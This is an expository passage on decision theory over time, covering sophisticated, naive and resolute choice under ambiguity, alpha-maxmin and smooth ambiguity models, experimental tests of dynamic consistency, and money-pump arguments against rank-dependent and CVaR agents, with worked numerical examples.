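When yellow pays 1, the safe alternative is worth 1/2 in the worst case. A naive agent turns it down because it plans to bet on black, which is worth 2/3, but then it bets on red. A sophisticated agent knows that it would bet on red, which is worth only 1/3 when evaluated at the start, so it takes the safe alternative. It would pay up to 1/6 to commit to betting on black. When yellow pays nothing, the safe alternative is worth only 1/6, and the agent prefers to wait and bet on red.

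Sophistication is usually modelled as a game between an agent's successive selves, but nobody can directly observe what the agent expects its later selves to do. Siniscalchi infers these expectations from how the agent ranks whole decision trees at the start. When yellow pays 1, his agent ranks a tree that allows only the bet on black above one that allows only the bet on red, but is indifferent between the red-only tree and one that allows both bets. The option of betting on black therefore adds no value for the agent when red is also available, which shows that it expects to choose red.

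Siniscalchi turns this pattern into an axiom and proves that, with some further assumptions, it characterises an agent that chooses the best plan it will actually follow. The result doesn't depend on the maxmin rule or on any particular way of updating. An observer could therefore test whether an agent is sophisticated, but the sophisticated agent still does worse than a resolute one, which would have bet on black and had a plan worth 2/3. The sophisticated agent may even prefer to avoid free information that would lead it to change its bet.

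### Which principle people give up

*Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2020) tested people's choices with a variation on Ellsberg's urn. The 157 participants in Rotterdam could win €10 by betting on the colour of a card.

The first bag held 33 red cards and 67 that were blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The researchers classified participants as ambiguity averse if they preferred red when betting on one colour, and blue and yellow together when betting on two. By this test, 51 people were ambiguity averse, 66 were neutral and 12 were ambiguity seeking. The other 28 gave mixed answers.

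The second bag held 200 numbered cards. The even cards and the odd cards each included 33 red cards and the same unknown numbers of blue and yellow cards. Participants first chose a colour to bet on if the drawn card was odd and a colour to bet on if it was even. They then learned whether the card was odd or even and chose again.

Someone who chose blue for odd cards and yellow for even ones had exactly 67 winning cards out of 200, however many blue cards there were. Choosing red both times gave only 66. But after learning that the card was odd, someone who had planned to bet on blue no longer knew the chance of winning, while red won with 33 of the 100 odd cards. An ambiguity-averse person who ignores the even cards at that point will switch to red.

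Among the 51 ambiguity-averse participants, 47% violated dynamic consistency by changing their planned colour, and 26% violated consequentialism, which the researchers measured by comparing the final choice with the choice from the first bag. Among the ambiguity-neutral participants, 21% violated each principle. The ambiguity-averse participants therefore changed their plans much more often than the ambiguity-neutral ones, but violated consequentialism only slightly more often.

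These figures probably understate how often ambiguity-averse people change their plans. Nineteen of the 51 satisfied both principles, but 18 of them had chosen red for both odd and even cards and so had no reason to switch. They had passed up the extra winning card, perhaps because they did not notice that blue and yellow could offset each other. Of the ambiguity-averse participants who combined blue and yellow, 17 switched to red after the news and 4 kept to their plan.

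Bleichrodt and colleagues compare their results with a 2012 experiment by Adam Dominiak and co-authors, who asked people to imagine the news instead of giving them real information. If choosing red both times doesn't count as consistent, 17.6% of ambiguity-averse participants were consistent in the newer experiment and 14.5% in the older one. In both experiments, 73% of all participants satisfied consequentialism.

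The stakes were small, since the extra winning card was worth only 5 cents on average. The test of consequentialism also assumes participants regarded the two bags as equivalent, although different people had filled them. When participants made their plans, they didn't know they would get to choose again, so the experiment can't show whether they would have foreseen their reversals.

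## The alpha-maxmin rule over time

A rectangular set of priors keeps an agent dynamically consistent if the agent considers only the worst case or only the best case. Beissner, Lin and Riedel (2017), in *Dynamically Consistent α-Maxmin Expected Utility*, show that rectangularity does not guarantee consistency when the agent gives some weight to both.

In their example, a price moves up or down twice. The agent thinks the probability of a rise lies between 1/4 and 3/4 each time and allows every combination of these probabilities, so its set of priors is rectangular. The agent has linear utility and α = 1/2. Asset X pays 8 if the price rises and then falls, 4 if it falls and then rises, and nothing otherwise. Asset Y pays 4.1 if the price rises first and 2.2 if it falls first.

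| | After a rise | After a fall | At the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, worst case | 2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| X, best case | 6 | 3 | 5.25 |
| Value of X | 4 | 2 | 3.25 |
| Value of Y | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.15 |

The agent prefers X at the start, but it will prefer Y after the first price move, whether up or down. A naive agent that can exchange X for Y at that point chooses X and then exchanges it.

### Why one number per node is not enough

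The worst prior for X as a whole is unfavourable at both moves, and the best prior is favourable at both. An agent that mixes worst and best separately at each move also counts two cases in between:

| Prior for the first move | Prior for the second move | Expected payoff of X |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | Unfavourable | 1.25 |
| Unfavourable | Favourable | 3.75 |
| Favourable | Unfavourable | 1.75 |
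| Favourable | Favourable | 5.25 |

The average of the first and last rows is 3.25, the value of X at the start. The average of all four rows is 3, the value at the start of an asset that pays 4 after a rise and 2 after a fall. X is worth those same amounts at the later nodes, but at the start it is worth 0.25 more than that asset.

The extra value arises because X is more ambiguous after a rise, where its expected payoff could be from 2 to 6, than after a fall, where it could be from 1 to 3. The best prior makes a rise likely and the worst prior makes it unlikely. At the start, the agent therefore gives more weight to the large upside after a rise than to the equally large downside. If the two ranges were equally wide, there would be no extra value.

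A maxmin agent needs only the worst case at each later node, but an alpha-maxmin agent needs both the worst and the best case, which it can't recover after combining them into a single value.

For a general α, the value of X at the start is α(1 − α) higher than the value calculated stage by stage. The difference is zero only when α is 0 or 1. For any α in between, an asset that pays slightly more than X's value at each later node produces the same reversal.

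### Mixing worst and best at every stage

Beissner and colleagues restore consistency by nesting the rule:

Uₜ = α · min over P in C of E_P[Uₜ₊₁] + (1 − α) · max over P in C of E_P[Uₜ₊₁],

where each expectation uses what the agent knows at time t. X is now worth 3 at the start and Y is still worth 3.15, so the agent ranks Y first throughout. It is consistent for the same reason as a nested CVaR agent.

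Like other nested agents, this agent cares about when it receives news. If it learned both price moves at once, it would value X at 3.25 instead of 3. The weight α also no longer describes its attitude to whole plans. Valuing X at 3 corresponds to a weight of 9/16 on the worst case for the whole plan, while the weight for Y is still 1/2. Beissner and colleagues show that using the same weight at every stage generally produces a whole-plan weight that varies from plan to plan.

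Their second example shows how much the number of stages can matter. An asset starts at 1, and its logarithm follows a Brownian motion, a continuous random movement, for two periods. The movement has a variance of 1 per period and an unknown drift between −1 and 0. The expected final price therefore lies between about 0.37 and 2.72. At α = 1/2, the value depends on how often the agent applies the rule:

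| Equal stages | Value of the asset |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 1.05 |
| Continuous limit | 1.00 |

In the continuous limit, the value of a plan changes according to

dU = −[α · min over θ of θσ + (1 − α) · max over θ of θσ] dt + σ dB,

and ends at the utility of the final outcome. Here B is the random movement, θ is the drift that the agent thinks it may have, and σ is how strongly the plan's value responds to it. The expression in brackets mixes the worst and best expected changes over the next instant. The agent still uses the alpha-maxmin rule, but only for the immediate future.

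### What becomes of α

Suppose the drift can lie anywhere between −κ and κ. The worst expected change is then −κ|σ| and the best is κ|σ|, so the mixture is

−α · κ|σ| + (1 − α) · κ|σ| = −(2α − 1) · κ|σ|.

When α is above 1/2, the alpha-maxmin agent has the same value as a maxmin agent that thinks the drift lies between −(2α − 1)κ and (2α − 1)κ. Some optimism therefore has the same effect as less ambiguity. With α = 0.75, the agent behaves like a pure pessimist with a range half as wide. When α is below 1/2, it behaves like a pure optimist with the range multiplied by 1 − 2α.

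At α = 1/2 the range shrinks to a single point, so the agent maximises expected utility and ambiguity no longer affects its choices, however large κ is. The same happens in the two-move tree, where the recursive agent with α = 1/2 treats each move as a fair coin toss and values X at the average of 0, 8, 4 and 0. The range doesn't have to be centred on zero. In the Brownian example, the agent acts as though the drift were −1/2, the midpoint of its range.

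In Beissner and colleagues' model of asset prices, the extra return that investors demand for ambiguity rises with α between 1/2 and 1. If κ = 0.3 and a stock has 20% volatility and a payoff that rises with the random movement, the extra return is zero at α = 0.5, 3 percentage points at α = 0.75 and 6 points at α = 1.

The recursive α adjusts how cautious or optimistic the agent is, but changing it has the same effect as changing the range of priors. Beissner and colleagues say that their version still distinguishes ambiguity from the agent's attitude towards it. In the symmetric case, however, an observer can infer only the product (2α − 1)κ from the agent's choices. An agent with α = 0.75 and κ = 0.4 behaves exactly like one with α = 1 and κ = 0.2, so the observer cannot tell whether the agent is more optimistic or better informed.

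The static rule has a milder form of this problem. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) notes that different combinations of α and a set of priors can produce the same ranking. If α is known and differs from 1/2, only one set of priors produces that ranking.

### Keeping the static rule and planning around it

A sophisticated agent can instead keep the static rule and treat its later selves as other players, much as rank-dependent investors do in the equilibrium models described earlier. If X cannot be exchanged for Y after the first move, the sophisticated agent values X at 3.25 and the recursive agent values it at 3. If the exchange is possible, the sophisticated agent knows that it will make it, so it values the opportunity to hold X at 3.15 and would pay up to 0.10 at the start to rule out the exchange. The recursive agent would pay nothing to rule it out, because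 it intends to end up with Y anyway.

Li, Luo and Xiong applied the equilibrium approach to portfolio choice in 2019. *Optimal Investment Strategy for α-Robust Utility Maximization Problem* also studies an investor who is unsure of a stock's expected return. It derives the precommitted strategy, which is best as judged at the start, and two kinds of equilibrium strategy.

Fan, He and Wu (2025), in *Dynamic Asset Pricing with α-MEU Model*, use this approach for a whole market. Their agent owns all the assets in an economy and is unsure how fast its income will grow. At every moment, the agent applies the static rule to all future consumption. They define equilibrium as Hu and colleagues did for continuous trading.

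They prove that asset prices are the same as if the agent maximised expected utility and believed in one particular growth rate. This rate is an average of the lowest and highest possible rates, with weights proportional to

α / δ₋ for the lowest and (1 − α) / δ₊ for the highest,

where δ₋ and δ₊ are the shares of wealth that the agent would consume each year if it were certain of the lowest or the highest rate.

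For example, suppose growth has a volatility of 2% and its average rate lies between 1% and 3%. Let the agent discount the future at 2% a year and have a relative risk aversion of 2, so that δ₋ is 2.96% and δ₊ is 4.96%. The growth rate that the agent acts on is then as follows:

| α | Recursive rule | Static rule with equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 0.75 | 1.50% | 1.33% |
| 0.5 | 2.00% | 1.75% |
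| 0.25 | 2.50% | 2.28% |
| 0 | 3.00% | 3.00% |

Under the static rule, this agent is still cautious at α = 1/2. Extra wealth is worth more to it if growth will be low, so the worst case influences its choices more than the best case does, despite the equal weights. It acts on the midpoint of 2% only when α is about 0.37. With logarithmic utility, δ₋ and δ₊ are equal and the two columns match.

In Fan and colleagues' model, a higher α always makes the agent more pessimistic, as expected. But the α at which the agent is neither optimistic nor pessimistic depends on its risk aversion and on how much ambiguity it faces. With relative risk aversion above 1 and α strictly between 0 and 1/2, widening the range of growth rates first makes the agent more optimistic and then more pessimistic.

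*Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity* (Huang and Yu, 2019) studies an agent that must decide when to collect a payoff. Huang and Yu start with any stopping rule and ask, in each state, whether the agent would want to stop now if its later selves followed that rule. The answers form a new rule, and Huang and Yu repeat the step until the rule no longer changes. For a single randomly moving quantity with unknown drift and volatility, they prove that this procedure always reaches an equilibrium, even if the set of priors is not rectangular.

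There can be several equilibria, so the agent may still have to choose among them. In an example where the payoff resembles a put option, Huang and Yu find all the equilibria and identify the best one. An agent with a higher α stops sooner, because waiting is worth more when volatility is high and a more cautious agent gives more weight to the possibility that it is low.

### Smooth aversion to ambiguity

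The smooth ambiguity model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed in 2005, doesn't single out extreme priors. The agent assigns each possible prior μ a probability π(μ) and ranks plans by

Σ π(μ) · φ(E_μ[u(X)]).

A concave function φ makes the agent dislike plans whose expected utility varies from one prior to another. Since no prior suddenly becomes the worst, a plan's value changes smoothly as the plan changes.

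Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, ask when this agent can satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism. They consider an agent that first learns which of two events has occurred, with some uncertainty remaining after either one. For a strictly concave φ, they find only three possibilities:

- The agent's preferences show no ambiguity about which event will occur.
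- They show no ambiguity about what happens after each event.
- The function φ is exponential, and the agent's ranking of continuations after an event is the same for every probability that the event might have had.

The last possibility is more demanding than it looks. Suppose event E has a probability of either 1/3 or 2/3, and the agent considers both equally likely. If E occurs, the agent can take 3.1 for certain or draw a ball from an urn. Either every ball in the urn pays 10 or every ball pays nothing, and the agent considers these two cases equally likely. The urn's contents are independent of the probability of E. Utility is linear and φ(z) = −exp(−0.3z).

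If the agent receives nothing when E does not occur, it plans to draw from the urn, because the draw is as good as a sure 3.21. If it receives 10 when E does not occur, the draw is only as good as a sure 3.02, so it plans to take the 3.1. Once E has occurred, an agent that ignores the other branch must reverse one of these plans.

This happens because a higher probability of E raises the stakes of the choice after E, and an agent with an exponential φ is more cautious when the stakes are higher. The draw would be as good as 3.80 if the agent knew that E had probability 1/3, but only as good as 2.83 if the agent knew that the probability was 2/3. The payment on the other branch changes how much weight the agent gives to each possibility.

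The agent would be consistent if a higher probability of E came with less extreme beliefs about the urn. For example, when E has probability 2/3, the agent could assign probability 1/4 to all the balls winning, 1/2 to half of them winning, and 1/4 to none winning. The draw would then be as good as 3.80 in both cases. Savochkin and colleagues give a similar example to show that their condition can hold, but it's hard to see why an agent's beliefs about an urn should follow this pattern. Unrelated beliefs at separate stages are natural for a maxmin agent with a rectangular set, but they are not enough to make this agent consistent.

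### A condition for many rules at once

Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2026), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, study what consistent rules have in common. They require an agent's preferences to be monotone, so that a plan is at least as good as another if it gives at least as much discounted utility in every state of the world. They also require the preferences to be recursive, which means that they are dynamically consistent and that neither past consumption nor a common delay changes how the agent ranks plans.

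Such an agent has one rule, I₀, for valuing the total discounted utility of a whole plan, and another, I₁, for valuing the next step. Marinacci and colleagues prove that adding a sure amount of utility to every outcome must raise the value under either rule by exactly that amount. The agent's aversion to ambiguity therefore cannot fall as it becomes better off. If T is the total discounted utility from the next period onward and β is the discount factor, the two rules must also satisfy

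I₀(T) = β · I₁( I₀(T given the next shock) / β ).

For an agent with a single prior, this equation is the law that the average of conditional averages equals the overall average. For a maxmin agent, it is rectangularity. The static alpha-maxmin rule passes the test with a sure amount but fails this equation. In the two-move tree with no discounting, X has the same values after the first move as an asset that pays 4 or 2, but X is worth 3.25 at the start and the other asset is worth 3. A one-step rule would give both assets the same starting value, because it computes that value only from the values after the first move.

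The result leaves little choice for an agent that also likes hedging, in the sense that a mixture of two equally good plans is never worse than either. Its preferences must be variational, which means that it ranks plans by

min over P of { E_P[T] + c(P) },

where T now includes current utility and c(P) is a penalty that is larger for less plausible priors. Maxmin is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the set of priors and infinite outside it. Marinacci and colleagues first prove their results for an agent that faces the same ambiguity every period, as if it drew from a new Ellsberg urn each time. They then extend the main theorem to agents that learn, with a separate equation for each history.

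An agent that becomes less averse to ambiguity as it grows richer can still have recursive preferences if it gives up monotonicity. It may then prefer one plan even though another gives at least as much total utility in every state, because it also cares about how the uncertainty unfolds.

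## Money pumps and the replies to them

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that leaves the agent worse off whatever happens. The usual example is an agent with circular preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells a story from 1955 about a job candidate who prefers an assistant professorship to a full one for the pay, an associate professorship to the assistant one for the prestige, and the full professorship to the associate one, also for the prestige. A dean charges the candidate $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, the candidate has the original contract back and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

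An agent that ranks plans by rank-dependent utility or CVaR has no circular preferences, because it gives every plan a single number. But its ranking can change when news rules out a branch, so a trader can still profit by making one offer before the news and another after it.

### Three agents and one coin

In the earlier coin toss, heads pays 10, and tails offers a choice between a sure 4 and a fair gamble on 0 or 10. Before the toss, the agent with w(p) = p² values the plan to gamble at 5.625 and the safe plan at 5.5. After tails, it values the gamble at 2.5, less than the sure 4.

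Suppose a naive agent holds a contract for the safe plan. Before the coin toss, a trader offers to exchange it for a contract for the gamble plan, for a fee of 0.1. The agent accepts, because it values the gamble plan at 5.525 after the fee and the safe plan at 5.5. If the coin lands tails, the trader offers to reverse the exchange for a fee of 1. The agent accepts again, because it prefers a sure 3 to a gamble it values at 2.5. It ends up with 9.9 on heads or 2.9 on tails, while the original contract would have paid 10 or 4. The trader could have charged up to 0.125 for the first exchange and up to 1.5 for the second.

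A sophisticated agent knows that it would take the 4 after tails, so the toss is worth 5.5 to it. If the trader offers to remove the 4 for a fee of 0.1, the agent accepts, because the plan to gamble is worth 5.525 even after the fee. It then gets 9.9 on heads, and either 9.9 or −0.1 after tails. If it had refused the offer and gambled anyway, it would have received 0.1 more in every case. Its loss is less blatant than the naive agent's, because it would not have gambled after refusing.

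A resolute agent declines the trader's offer and gambles after tails. It pays the trader nothing, but it turns down a sure 4 for a gamble that it then values at 2.5.

The trader's profit from any one toss is limited, and each new round requires another toss. The dean has no such limit.

### An argument for independence

Gustafsson uses the sophisticated agent's predicament to argue that violating independence is irrational. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but prefers a mixture of B and C to the same mixture with A in place of B. In the coin example, A is the sure 4, B is the gamble and C is the 10 on heads.

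The agent starts with the mixture containing B. The trader first offers the same mixture with slightly less money in every outcome. If the agent refuses and the coin then leads to B, the trader offers A in exchange for B. The agent would accept, so refusing the first offer effectively leaves it with the mixture containing A. It therefore accepts the first offer and loses money, although it could have kept the original mixture by refusing both offers.

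To conclude that the agent's preferences are at fault, Gustafsson relies on six premises:

1. A strict preference has some margin, so the agent would pay at least a small amount to get what it prefers. This rules out an agent that escapes by never paying for anything. In the coin example, the margin is 0.125.
2. The agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account.
3. Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. This is consequentialism, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability.
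4. A rational agent that knows the whole problem in advance does not pay for something it could have kept for free.
5. The decision tree is possible.
6. Preferences that would force an otherwise rational agent to make such a payment in some possible situation are themselves irrational.

The second premise is weaker than it may seem. Critics of backward reasoning point out that an agent that has already made a mistake may have no reason to trust its later choices. *Money-Pump Arguments* avoids this problem by using trees in which the recommended choice ends the agent's decisions. Suppose refusing the trader's first offer were rational. The agent could then reach the second offer without having made a mistake, and it would accept. Refusing the first offer would therefore be worth only 5.5, while accepting it would be worth 5.525, so refusing would be a mistake, which contradicts the supposition.

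The framework also assumes reduction, although the list does not include it. Gustafsson defines a prospect as a probability distribution over final outcomes, so the framework cannot represent an agent that values the same odds differently when they come in two stages.

Some critics object that money-pump arguments prove too much, because an endless series of offers could ruin even an expected-utility agent. A trader could make each acceptance look like a gain by paying the agent a little more each time, but take everything back and charge a fee if the agent never stops. Gustafsson replies that rationality cannot require an agent with foresight to accept every offer. If the agent expected to accept all the later offers, it would see that accepting the first led to a loss, and would refuse it.

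### Earlier and stronger versions

The economist Jerry Green published a forerunner of this argument in 1987. He asked which agents would "make book" against themselves, that is, accept trades that add up to a sure loss. His condition for avoiding this is that the agent never prefers a mixture of two lotteries to both of them, which is a weaker requirement than independence.

An optimistic agent with linear utility and w(p) = √p violates Green's condition. It values an even chance of 100 or nothing at 70.7, so it prefers a sure 71. But it values a coin toss between the sure 71 and that lottery at about 76. If it starts with 71, it would pay 4 to exchange that for the toss. If the toss gives it the lottery, it would then trade the lottery for a sure 70.9. It therefore ends up with either 67 or 66.9. The agent with w(p) = p² meets Green's condition because it dislikes mixtures. A trader can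 exploit that agent only if its starting position already depends on a chance event, as the coin contracts do.

Gustafsson also has a pump for people with Allais's preferences who have no settled preference between A and B on their own. The agent with w(p) = p² can illustrate it, because that agent prefers the safe plan when heads pays nothing (1 against 0.625) and the gamble plan when heads pays 10. An extra coin toss now decides which of two contracts the agent receives:

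- On heads, it gets the safe plan with 10 as the prize on the other branch.
- On tails, it gets the gamble plan with nothing on the other branch.

After this first toss, a trader offers to swap whichever plan the agent holds, safe or gamble, for the other at a price of 0.1. The agent accepts either way. Seen from the start, the exchanges leave the overall odds of every prize unchanged and cost the agent 0.1 for certain. An agent that foresees this will pay the trader 0.05 at the start to make no further offers, even though it could have kept the original arrangement for free by refusing them all. Raiffa's urn, by contrast, produced a reversal but did not leave the agent worse off in every case.

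These arguments cover agents whose strict preferences reverse, but not an agent that prefers A to B and is indifferent between the two mixtures. To rule out this case, Gustafsson also assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and that making one possible prize worse always makes a lottery worse. CVaR violates the last assumption because it ignores how good the best outcomes are. A CVaR agent can reject this extension of the argument, but it must then defend being indifferent to a loss that may well occur.

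### Risk the agent has already borne

Machina rejects the third premise. After tails, his agent still judges the gamble as part of the whole plan, so it prefers to gamble. If the trader then offers the 4 at a price of 1, the agent refuses, because accepting would make the whole plan pay 10 or 3, which it values at only 4.75.

Machina supports this view with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, but prefers tossing a coin to either. If the coin favours Abigail, the mother then prefers to give her the treat, which seems reasonable because she has already tossed the coin.

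Gustafsson agrees that the mother is rational but denies that she needs to consider what can no longer happen. She cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly. He distinguishes outcomes in this way only where it is rational to prefer one to the other. On his view, an agent that lost a coin toss for money has no similar reason to care what heads would have paid.

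In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson offer a reason why past chances might still matter. They suggest that chances have value in themselves, and that a 50% chance of a good can be worth more than half as much as the good. Spreading chances evenly among people or among possible states of the world is then worthwhile.

In one of Bradley and Stefánsson's examples, a planner can give a good to one person, R, or toss a coin between two others, B and G, at a small cost to whoever wins. The planner prefers the toss because it spreads the chances. But once B has won, giving the good to R would avoid the small cost, so a planner who looks only at the goods would abandon the plan and switch to R. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that the toss has already benefited both B and G by giving them a real chance, and that switching would destroy this benefit. A planner who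 understands this in advance can expect to keep to the plan without acting against any preference. The planner also has no reason to toss again, because a second toss would give G an overall chance of three quarters and B only one quarter.

Bradley and Stefánsson treat Ellsberg's urn differently. An agent that prefers known chances to unknown ones may start with a bet whose chance of winning is known, then learn something that makes that chance unknown. Sticking to the bet would bring no lasting benefit and would mean ignoring what the agent has learned. They therefore recommend giving up reduction in this case, arguing that a choice with news along the way differs from one without it.

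The fairness argument does not extend easily to the coin example. The planner who switches to R takes something away from B and G, but no one else loses anything when an agent takes the 4 after tails. The agent would need some other reason to think that the lost chance of 10 still matters.

### Pricing bets together

In *Replies to Commentators*, Lara Buchak (2017) defends agents with rank-dependent preferences against the related charge that bookmakers can make them pass up free money. She discusses James Joyce's example of Jacob, who has linear utility and w(p) = p². One bookmaker will sell him a bet for 10 cents that pays $1 if an event with probability 0.3 occurs. Another will pay him 50 cents to take the opposite side, on which he owes $1 if the event occurs.

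Considered alone, the first bet is worth 0.3² × 100 = 9 cents to Jacob, so he refuses it. He would want at least 51 cents for the second, so he refuses that too. Yet the payoffs of the two bets cancel out, and accepting both would leave him 40 cents richer whatever happened.

Buchak replies that Jacob should price a bet in the context of the other bets he holds or expects. Once he has the first bet, the second removes all his risk, so he needs only 9 cents to accept it. Joyce objects that Jacob will refuse the first bet, so he will never be in that position. Buchak answers that Jacob will refuse it only if he treats each choice as his last. If he knows about both bets, he will plan to accept both. If he does not know about the second, missing the 40 cents does not show he is irrational. Gustafsson likewise requires that the victim of a money pump know the whole arrangement in advance.

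This defence works for Jacob even if he is sophisticated, because he will want the second bet when the time comes. It does not help the sophisticated agent in the coin example, which will not want to gamble after tails.

According to Thoma's *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, R. A. Briggs argued in 2015 that sure losses of this second kind show that such an agent is irrational, and Buchak replied that they need not show this. Briggs traces the problem to how, under Buchak's theory, the value of part of a gamble depends on the larger gamble that contains it. An agent may therefore have to give up sophistication to avoid the loss. The objection applies equally to the naive agent, but not to a resolute agent that considers the whole tree, because rank-dependent utility never ranks a plan above another that pays more in every outcome.

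One defence of the sophisticated agent is that it never had the option of gambling for free, because it cannot make its later self gamble. The 0.1 therefore buys something it could not otherwise get. *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts that paying may be rational given the agent's preferences, but replies that those preferences are the reason the free plan is unavailable. The dispute is then about the sixth premise. Buchak's supporters can agree that these preferences are sometimes costly but deny that this makes them irrational.

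### Keeping to the plan

McClennen's resolute agent avoids the expense altogether. Gustafsson identifies six ways in which an agent might manage this, and rejects them all as answers to money-pump arguments:

| How the agent keeps to its plan | Gustafsson's reply |
|---|---|
| It acts against its present preference | Choosing an option one disprefers, all things considered, is irrational |
| It changes its preferences to fit the plan | If it must change them to escape exploitation, the original ones seem irrational |
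| It makes itself unable to deviate | Adopting a plan does not remove this ability, and a device that did would be an extra option |
| It has a second-order preference for being steadfast | Its overall preferences should already include this |
| It treats keeping to the plan as part of the outcome | A past decision is not in itself a reason, and a lost opportunity is a sunk cost |
| It keeps to the plan unless it prefers to deviate | This does not help when it does prefer to deviate |

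McClennen proposed versions of the second, fourth and fifth approaches at different times. Gustafsson cites David Gauthier and Buchak for the first. Gauthier defends it by arguing that an agent that follows its plan still does better than it would have expected to do without one. Gustafsson answers that this comparison no longer applies once the agent prefers to deviate, as it does after tails in the coin example. The agent is then choosing between a gamble worth 2.5 and a sure 4, rather than between having a plan and not having one.

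Thoma disagrees with this answer. She argues that only the utility function represents an agent's goals, and that the weighting function describes how the agent pursues them. If so, a resolute agent can act against its current ranking of gambles without acting contrary to its goals. Thoma also observes that people often manage to follow their long-term preferences, for example when they judge an investment by its long-term return although they could sell it at any time.

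Gustafsson also objects to the second approach that changing one's preferences is an action and may take effort. If that effort lowers the coin agent's value by 0.2, becoming resolute is worth 5.425 and paying the trader 0.1 is worth 5.525, so the agent does better to pay. An agent with a free and reliable way to bind itself escapes the trader, but that is because it faces an easier problem, so its escape does not vindicate its preferences. For a bank or an engineer who can write a rule into a program, that easier problem may be the only one that matters.

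### Resolute choice in the long run

Thoma argues that resolute choice creates a different problem for Buchak's theory. Paul Samuelson offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Samuelson proved that an expected-utility agent cannot give both answers if it would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth it could reach during the series.

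A rank-dependent agent can. With linear utility and w(p) = p², the value of the bets rises with their number:

| Number of bets | Expected gain | Rank-dependent value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | −25 |
| 2 | 100 | −12.5 |
| 3 | 150 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 5,000 | about 4,155 |

(Thoma gives 4,004.56 for a hundred bets, but the formula yields the higher figure.)

Now suppose the colleague receives the bets one a day for a hundred days and learns the results only at the end. If he is sophisticated, he knows he would refuse the last bet. He therefore treats the one before it as the last, and so on back to the first, and refuses them all. He would pay thousands of dollars to bind himself to accept them. If he is resolute, he accepts every bet, because that is the best plan.

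This seems to favour resolute choice, but Thoma points out that people face a long series of small risks throughout their lives, such as taking a train instead of a bicycle or trying an unfamiliar restaurant. Decision theorists commonly hold that an agent may simplify its problem only if it has good reason to think it would make the same choice in the full problem. A resolute agent must then consider all these risks together. Buchak herself proved that the average value of a repeated bet approaches the bet's expected utility as the number of repetitions grows. The resolute agent therefore treats small risks almost exactly as an expected-utility agent would, and the colleague has no good reason to refuse even one bet.

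The same thing happens to the choice after tails in the coin example. Suppose an agent with w(p) = p² faces several independent choices between a sure 4 and a fair gamble on 0 or 10, and learns the results only at the end. With seven choices, it values gambling every time at 27.7 and taking the sure payments at 28. With eight, the values are 32.1 and 32, so it gambles every time, as an agent that cared only about the mean would.

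An agent could avoid this by considering only a few choices at a time, or by being resolute only on some occasions. Thoma replies that the theory would then allow almost any behaviour. A very cautious agent might accept the colleague's bet because it looks far ahead, while a bolder one refuses because it looks at one bet at a time. Buchak intends the weighting function to describe a stable attitude to risk, and it would no longer do so.

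Thoma extends her argument to every theory meant to make sense of the colleague's answers. At λ = 0.5, for example, static CVaR values one bet at −100 and a hundred at about 3,800. Nested CVaR values a hundred bets, revealed one by one, at −10,000, and adding more bets never makes the total positive.

Her conclusion depends on the risks being small and reasonably independent. She says that she is speculating when she extends Buchak's result to a varied series of gambles, and she proves nothing about that case. Averaging does little to help a pension saver whose investments all fall together, or a patient deciding on a single dangerous operation. Rank-dependent preferences, and the reversals that come with them, can still matter in such cases.

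### Which CVaR agents a trader can exploit

In the earlier CVaR example, with λ = 0.5, a fair coin pays 20 or nothing, and the agent then chooses between a sure 10 and an even chance of 0 or 30. The best plan is to gamble only if the coin pays nothing, which has a CVaR of 15. Taking the sure 10 after either result has a CVaR of 10.

Suppose a naive agent that reapplies CVaR at each node holds a contract for the sure 10 after either a win or a loss. It pays a trader 4 to exchange this contract for the best plan, which it values at 11 after the fee, compared with 10 for the contract. After a loss, it values the gamble at 0, so it pays 9 to get the sure 10 back. It finishes with 26 after a win and −3 after a loss, whereas keeping the original contract would have left it with 30 or 10.

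A sophisticated agent that reapplies CVaR would pay the trader 4 to remove the sure 10 after a loss. A nested agent would not pay for this, because it agrees with its later self that the sure 10 is better. But it would pay 4 for a machine that carries out the best plan in one go and shows only the total. The nested agent values that total, as a single draw, at 15, or 11 after the fee, whereas the best value it can get in two stages is 10.

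An agent that keeps the threshold of 30 still prefers the gamble after a loss, so it can carry out the best plan without paying for any of these services.

| Agent | What it pays for | Total after a win | Total after a loss | Without the payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive re-planner | Changing its contract and changing it back | 26 | −3 | 30; 10 |
| Sophisticated re-planner | Losing the sure 10 after a loss | 26 | −4 or 26 | 30; 0 or 30 |
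| Nested | Having both stages resolved at once | 26 | −4 or 26 | 30; 0 or 30 |
| Threshold-tracking | Nothing | 30 | 0 or 30 | 30; 0 or 30 |

The two re-planning agents pay because their rankings change after the toss. The nested agent's ranking does not change, so no trader can sell it a plan and then charge it to switch back. It pays because it violates reduction, meaning that it values a two-stage gamble differently from a single draw with the same odds. If it dislikes watching uncertainty resolve in stages, the machine gives it something it values. If it cares only about the final total, it has paid 4 for odds it could have had for free. Gustafsson's pump for independence does not work on this agent, because that pump assumes reduction.

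The threshold-tracking agent is safe because it maximises expected utility with u(x) = min(x, 30) once it has fixed its threshold. It can use the same function to judge unexpected offers. If it recalculated the threshold after each offer, it would become a re-planner, and the trader could exploit it in the same way.

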